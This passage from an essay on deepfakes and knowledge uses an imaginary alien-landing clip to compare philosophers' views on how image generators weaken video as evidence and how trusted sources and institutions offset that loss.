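Fakes can also do harm when a viewer's belief is true. Philosophers often discuss a traveller who passes through a district full of false barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. The traveller correctly believes it is a barn, but only by luck, and many philosophers deny that this belief counts as knowledge. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* applies this problem to recordings, and Harris's *Real Fakes* also argues that fakes can prevent knowledge without preventing true belief. A person who scrolls past a hundred convincing alien fakes and then believes a genuine clip is like the traveller. A person who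 finds the clip on the observatory's own site depends much less on luck, because fakes are rare there.

### Trust in the people behind the picture

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks Rini's starting point is wrong. Nobody blames a thermometer for a false reading, but a person who trusts one relies on the people who designed, tested and maintained it. Habgood-Coote argues that viewers of photographs likewise rely on a social practice with rules about taking, editing and publishing pictures. According to the philosopher Dominic Lopes, whom he quotes, trust in news photographs survived Photoshop because altering them, though easy, was unprofessional and editors punished it.

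On this view, a deceptive deepfake breaks rules that people were already breaking with misleading edits and false captions. Habgood-Coote therefore calls the effect of deepfakes a quantitative downgrade, and denies that they change the kind of thing people learn from video. He also doubts that testimony needs a different kind of evidence to check it. People can check one witness against another, so it might not be a disaster if videos became another form of testimony.

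History gives Habgood-Coote some support. After the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of supposed spirits, the *New York World* asked in 1869, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1985 the magazine *Whole Earth Review* put a faked UFO on its cover and announced "the end of photography as evidence of anything". People kept using photographs as evidence after both warnings.

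But a quantitative downgrade can be very large. In the worked example, changing one number lowered belief in a moderately improbable claim from 83% to 5%.

In *Video on demand*, Harris (2021) writes that a video's evidential power comes "not solely from its content, but also from its source". An audience may reject a very realistic video from a dubious source and accept a poor one from a source it trusts. Harris thinks the spread of deepfakes is unlikely to change this, so people could remove much of the danger by trusting the right sources.

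Habgood-Coote notes that Rini could take this as a concession, because a video that needs a trusted source has already lost its independence. They then disagree about whether images ever had that independence. The Cottingley case suggests that the source mattered long before deepfakes. Rini quotes Arthur Conan Doyle arguing that one girl's "own frank nature" was a sufficient guarantee that the fairies were not cardboard. Doyle relied on the source as well as the picture, and both misled him.

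### What keeps most pictures honest

Atencia-Linares and Artiga agree with Fallis that deepfakes reduce the information in videos, but they deny that the loss is a serious threat. Unlike Harris, they rely mainly on camera technology and less on social trust. Their model is animal signalling. A coral snake's coloured bands warn predators that it is venomous. Some harmless milk snakes have similar bands, and predators avoid them too. The warning keeps working as long as the mimics do not become too common.

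Biologists have identified several factors that keep such signals mostly honest, and Atencia-Linares and Artiga find counterparts in photography. The table applies their four factors to the imaginary clip.

| What keeps pictures honest | Everyday photographs | The anonymous alien clip | The observatory's clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interest in accuracy | Buyers and honest sellers both want a true picture of a flat | The sender may only want attention | Astronomers and the public both want good data |
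| An automatic process | The camera limits what a photographer can change | There may have been no camera | The camera runs without an operator |
| The cost of faking | An honest picture takes less effort than a fake | A fake costs less than a dollar | A faker must also get the clip past colleagues |
| Punishment | Newspapers discipline people who doctor pictures | Nobody knows whom to punish | A faker could lose a job and a career |

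The observatory's clip has most of these protections, while the anonymous one has none. This supports Harris's emphasis on the source, although Atencia-Linares and Artiga set out to defend photographs and videos in general.

The biggest change since Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote in 2022 is the ease of faking. They could say then that a convincing deepfake needed a graphics processor, editing skill and a large amount of footage of both people involved. *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (Blog of the APA, 2025) notes that by December 2025 it was becoming common to generate media from scratch. Atencia-Linares and Artiga did allow that photographs could lose their force if honest and dishonest pictures became equally easy to make.

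Taking a real photograph of a street is easier than faking one, but this has never been true of unusual events. In 1950, a person could fake a picture of a flying saucer in minutes by hanging a model on a thread, but might never have had the chance to photograph a real craft.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga also argue that fakes can't drive out genuine pictures, because fakes deceive people only while most pictures deserve trust. That is plausible for photographs as a whole, but a fake alien film benefits from the trust that people place in millions of genuine films of weddings and traffic. Every alien film could be fake without much reducing that trust.

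Their last argument is that believing videos can be worthwhile even if most are fake. Suppose that one clip in five is genuine, and that a viewer loses 10 units by ignoring a genuine clip and 1 unit by believing a fake. Someone who believes all five clips loses 4 units, while someone who ignores them all loses 10. This reasoning could justify sending a reporter to look for marks on the ground after the anonymous clip arrives. But it does not show that the clip is probably genuine, so it does not help anyone who offers the clip as proof.

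### How much the image adds to each source

The observatory's clip is more convincing than the anonymous one although the pictures are the same, so the difference must come from the source. Measuring how much the image contributes requires a different comparison, between each clip and the same claim made in words alone.

The table below uses illustrative figures and assumes that a real landing has a 0.5 chance of producing each kind of evidence. Anonymous stories about aliens are so common that a story alone has a likelihood ratio of 1. If no landing had happened, the observatory would still issue a written statement reporting one in 1 out of 5,000 cases. It would release a statement with a clip and its original file in 1 out of 100,000 such cases before AI video generators, and in 1 out of 50,000 now. The rate only doubles because generators make the clip easier for a dishonest employee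 to fake, but the employee would still have to deceive colleagues.

| Evidence of a landing | Likelihood ratio before generators | Likelihood ratio now |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous story | 1 | 1 |
| Anonymous story with the clip | 5,000 | 50 |
| Observatory's statement | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Observatory's statement with the clip | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The clip used to multiply the weight of the anonymous story by 5,000, and now multiplies it by 50. For the observatory's statement, the factor fell from 20 to 10. The image therefore did most for people whose word alone counted for little, and they have lost the most to image generators. Rini makes a related point about phone videos of police brutality, which gave Black Americans a way to confront a public that did not believe them. A farmer who films something strange is in a much less serious position, but for the same reason has more to lose from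 easily made fakes than an observatory does.

These figures support Rini's account of the past and Harris's advice for the present. The anonymous clip once carried more weight than the observatory's unsupported word, but it now carries a fiftieth as much. Even the present figure of 50 assumes that the newspaper received the clip directly rather than picking it from the week's most astonishing videos.

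Neither version is decisive evidence of an alien landing. If the prior odds are 1 to 1 billion, the observatory's clip raises them to 1 to 40,000. The observatory would need other kinds of evidence, such as radar data, marks on the ground and records from institutions it doesn't control.

### Whether viewers can tell a good source from a bad one

Harris's remedy depends on what he calls "appropriate patterns of trust". Viewers must know which sources deserve trust and whether a clip came from the source named beside it. Copies of a clip often lose their labels, and a hoaxer can put an observatory's name on a fake as easily as the observatory can put it on a real recording.

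Suppose that if nothing had happened, there would be a 1 in 200 chance of someone circulating a convincing fake under the observatory's name. The ratio for a clip that merely *appears* to come from the observatory is then

0.5 / (0.00002 + 0.005)

or about 100, compared with 25,000 for one that a viewer has confirmed. A viewer who looks for the clip on the observatory's own website can rule out most such fakes in a minute, but not all of them, because someone may have broken into the site. Harris discusses an attack of this kind from July 2020, when hackers promoted a bitcoin scam from the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 others. If such an attack had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the clip, the ratio would be about 4,200. Harris notes that taking over a trusted channel is still much harder than generating a deepfake, so protecting these channels is worthwhile.

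People may also disagree about which sources are good. Rini expects arguments over disputed tapes to follow party lines, with viewers believing denials from politicians they like. Similarly, a person who thinks official bodies hide evidence of aliens may trust an anonymous "leak" more than an observatory's statement that its cameras recorded nothing. Harris's advice won't settle a dispute with that person, because they already follow it, but with different sources.

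### Whether institutions adapt in time

Habgood-Coote is optimistic mainly because newspapers have solved a similar problem before. In the 1880s American journalists commonly added invented details to stories, and printers routinely altered photographs by hand. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote, "Everybody 'fakes'." By then reporters were turning "fake" into an insult as they built a profession around facts, and news photographers later did the same. The *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing composite pictures of current events in the 1920s and 1930s.

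The change took about half a century, which supports Rini's concern about the transition. Nobody alive remembers a time before recordings, and people who suddenly couldn't use them to check claims might become too trusting or too suspicious. Rini also doubts that nineteenth-century habits of judging witnesses would work when a claim can reach the whole world at once.

In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) replies to Rini and Fallis that deepfakes' power to do major harm is "highly conditional" in democracies with sophisticated mass media. The media would matter for the imaginary clip too. A newspaper with a science reporter can call the observatory before printing anything, but a viewer who sees the clip in a feed may never learn about the call.

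Some institutions have begun to adapt. The 2026 declaration on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence calls for independent observations and archived data before anyone announces a discovery. Rini worries that anyone could dismiss a tape by calling it a deepfake. Dashti's 2026 proposal for the International Criminal Court answers this worry because it would require objectors to give a concrete reason.

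Both examples concern institutions that already had procedures and members who could lose their standing, whereas an anonymous sender belongs to no profession that could expel them. The declaration excludes objects in the Earth's atmosphere, so it would not cover even the observatory's clip of a landed craft. Habgood-Coote suggests removing the financial rewards for harmful deepfakes, closing forums and taking down open-source tools, but taking down a tool now would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

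### The UFO investigators' rule of thumb

Investigators of UFO footage often give a clip only as much weight as its known origin supports. For example, one Metabunk member saw no reason to spend hours on an unsourced film of a blob crossing Saturn. Rini feared that people would come to treat recordings this way, while Harris recommends something close to it.

The rule is sound as a limit on how strongly a clip can support a claim, because extra detail adds little weight unless it is hard to fake.

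Images are worth examining even if they cannot settle a question on their own, because a picture can lead an investigator to its origin. Part of a word on an aircraft's wing helped Metabunk's members identify a flight, and a username still visible on the Maryland clip led Hillis to its maker. A picture can also refute a claim, no matter who supplies it. If the shadows in the observatory's clip pointed in two directions, investigators would doubt the clip despite the observatory's reputation and ask who had access to the camera.

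A known origin also doesn't identify the object, as the Pentagon's unresolved infrared videos show.
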